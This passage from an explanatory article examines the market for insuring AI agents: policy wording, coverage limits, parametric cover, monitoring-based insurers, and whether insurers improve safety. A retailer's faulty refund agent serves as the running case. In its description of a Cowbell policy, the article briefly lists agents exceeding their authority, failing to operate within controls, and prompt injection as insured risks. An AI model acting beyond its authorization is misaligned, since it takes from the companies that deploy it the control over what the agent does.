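Governments can cover losses that nobody else can. Under the US system for nuclear accidents, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the industry pays about the next $13 billion, with government backing for losses beyond that. The US also created a backstop for terrorism insurance after insurers withdrew in 2001 and left airlines and construction projects without the cover they needed. The program gave private insurers the confidence to return, but some evidence suggests that it encouraged them to take more risk. A government that offers a similar guarantee for AI should charge for it and require safety measures, and it will have more bargaining power before a disaster than after one.

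### What companies can buy

As of late 2026, a company can buy cover for AI either as part of another policy or separately. In April, Cowbell (2026) launched Prime One, a surplus lines cyber policy that explicitly covers AI-related incidents. It offers limits of up to $10 million to US companies with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion.

Armilla sells separate AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, including Chaucer. According to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*, the cover pays legal costs and liabilities when an AI system fails to perform as intended, for example by making critical errors or inventing facts. AgentInsured, a website about this market, lists coverage limits of $25 million or more for Armilla and $9.25 million for its competitor Testudo. AgentInsured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* says Armilla tests systems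 before insuring them and doesn't cover those used for medical diagnosis or mental health.

These limits would easily cover the retailer's $1,476,000 loss from a weekend of overpaid refunds, leaked data and defamation. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits for separate policies at $50 million and think the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times that amount. For most other companies, the policy's wording probably matters more than its limit.

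Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy that Cowbell will offer from January 1, 2027 to businesses that use agents. It applies after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, exposing data, producing inaccurate output or failing to operate within established controls. Nobody has to break in for the policy to apply, which solves a problem with ordinary cyber policies. The policy may pay to investigate and contain the incident, correct false output, and replace money that the company can't recover.

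The retailer's faulty update would probably count as an AI Incident, because the agent's decisions were inaccurate. But the cover for lost money applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures. Nobody manipulated the agent, and the retailer had authorized it to pay refunds of this size, so the retailer would have to argue that its controls failed. Cowbell's announcement mentions lawsuits over discrimination, copyright, injury and property damage, but not defamation, so the retailer should ask about the courier firm's lawsuit before it buys.

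Armilla's policy might pay for that lawsuit but wouldn't pay for the refunds, because they are the retailer's own loss and not a liability to somebody else. The retailer might need more than one AI policy, and could again have a loss that none of them covers. In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla began selling a package that combines cyber, professional liability and AI cover, with rules that set in advance which policy pays.

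Another option is parametric cover, which pays when a measurement crosses a set level, without an investigation of the loss. AgentInsured includes it in a survey of the market. A policy might pay the retailer $200,000 whenever a daily sample shows more than 5% of refunds to be wrong. The money would arrive quickly, but it might be much more or less than the loss. The retailer would also need to take the daily samples, which would make a 60-hour fault rare.

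Some newer sellers make testing or monitoring part of the product. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained insurance by getting AIUC-1 certification, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Klaimee, a startup listed on Y Combinator's website, promises an assessment and cover within 24 hours. It scans public data, asks 30 questions about governance and runs more than 100 tests. But if the tests were ordinary refund claims, an agent that gets 0.5% of them wrong would still have a 61% chance of passing 100 without an error.

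Harbor goes further by planning to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and bear the remaining risk itself, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Bearing that risk gives it a strong reason to make the monitoring work. But Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Harbor started with $10 million, which would pay for only 19 claims like the retailer's. If a mistake in its software let the same harmful action through at every client, Harbor would face all their claims at once. A buyer should therefore ask which insurer or reinsurer backs it.

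### Whether insurers make agents safer

Insurers lose money when policyholders have accidents, so they have a reason to prevent them. They can act as a kind of private regulator by requiring safeguards as a condition of cover, and they can change those requirements at each renewal without waiting for a legislature.

This has worked well in some fields. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anesthesiologists used pooled information from settled claims to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted those practices paid 15% to 25% less in premiums. Anesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues cite a widespread view that the project was a major reason.

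Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is much less encouraging. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify clients' security. Underwriters could therefore put a price on bad security but do little to improve it. Competition made this worse, because when premiums were falling, an insurer that insisted on stronger login checks could lose the client to one that didn't. Many insurers began to require these checks only after heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 from a surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.

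Insurance may even have encouraged some of these attacks, since criminals can demand more from a victim whose insurer will pay. It also covers only a small share of the damage, though the exact share is uncertain. Trout and colleagues report that insurance pays for 28% of losses in the average breach at an insured company, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. The economy-wide figure doesn't fit with their estimate of total losses, in the tens of trillions of dollars, because global cyber premiums are about $16 billion, less than 0.2% of even $10 trillion.

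Trout and colleagues reply that good cyber insurers did reduce losses. The 25% of large insurers with the lowest claims relative to premiums did far better than the market from 2018 to 2024, and their lead over the worst 25% grew during the ransomware surge. In a German survey, losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy.

Both comparisons are consistent with insurers reducing losses, but neither shows how much insurers contributed. If you sort insurers by their results, the top quarter will look good even if they were only lucky. Skilled underwriters may also have chosen safer clients without making anyone safer, and German companies that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

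Agents differ from computer networks in ways that help insurers. An underwriter can run thousands of trial refunds on a copy of an agent in a night and repeat them after an update. Records of an agent's ordinary mistakes are also less sensitive than records of a break-in because they rarely help attackers, so insurers should find them easier to share. Many of an agent's failures are accidents, like those in anesthesia, with no criminal adapting to each new safeguard. Prompt injection is an exception, and insurers will probably have as much trouble with it as they have had with hacking.

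Insurers may still choose not to use these advantages. They prefer to keep claims data to themselves, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some have helped clients hide damaging information to protect those clients from lawsuits. Trout and colleagues, like CSIS, want NIST to run a database where companies can report AI incidents, modeled on the one US pilots use to report near misses. Reinsurers could also refuse to support insurers that skip basic checks, which would stop an insurer from winning clients by asking less of them.

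One such check could be a timed drill. Before each renewal, the insurer would put a faulty update into a test copy of the agent on a Friday evening, without warning the staff, and record how long they take to stop it. A questionnaire can't show whether anyone is watching at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and for the retailer each hour of delay adds $9,600 to the bill.
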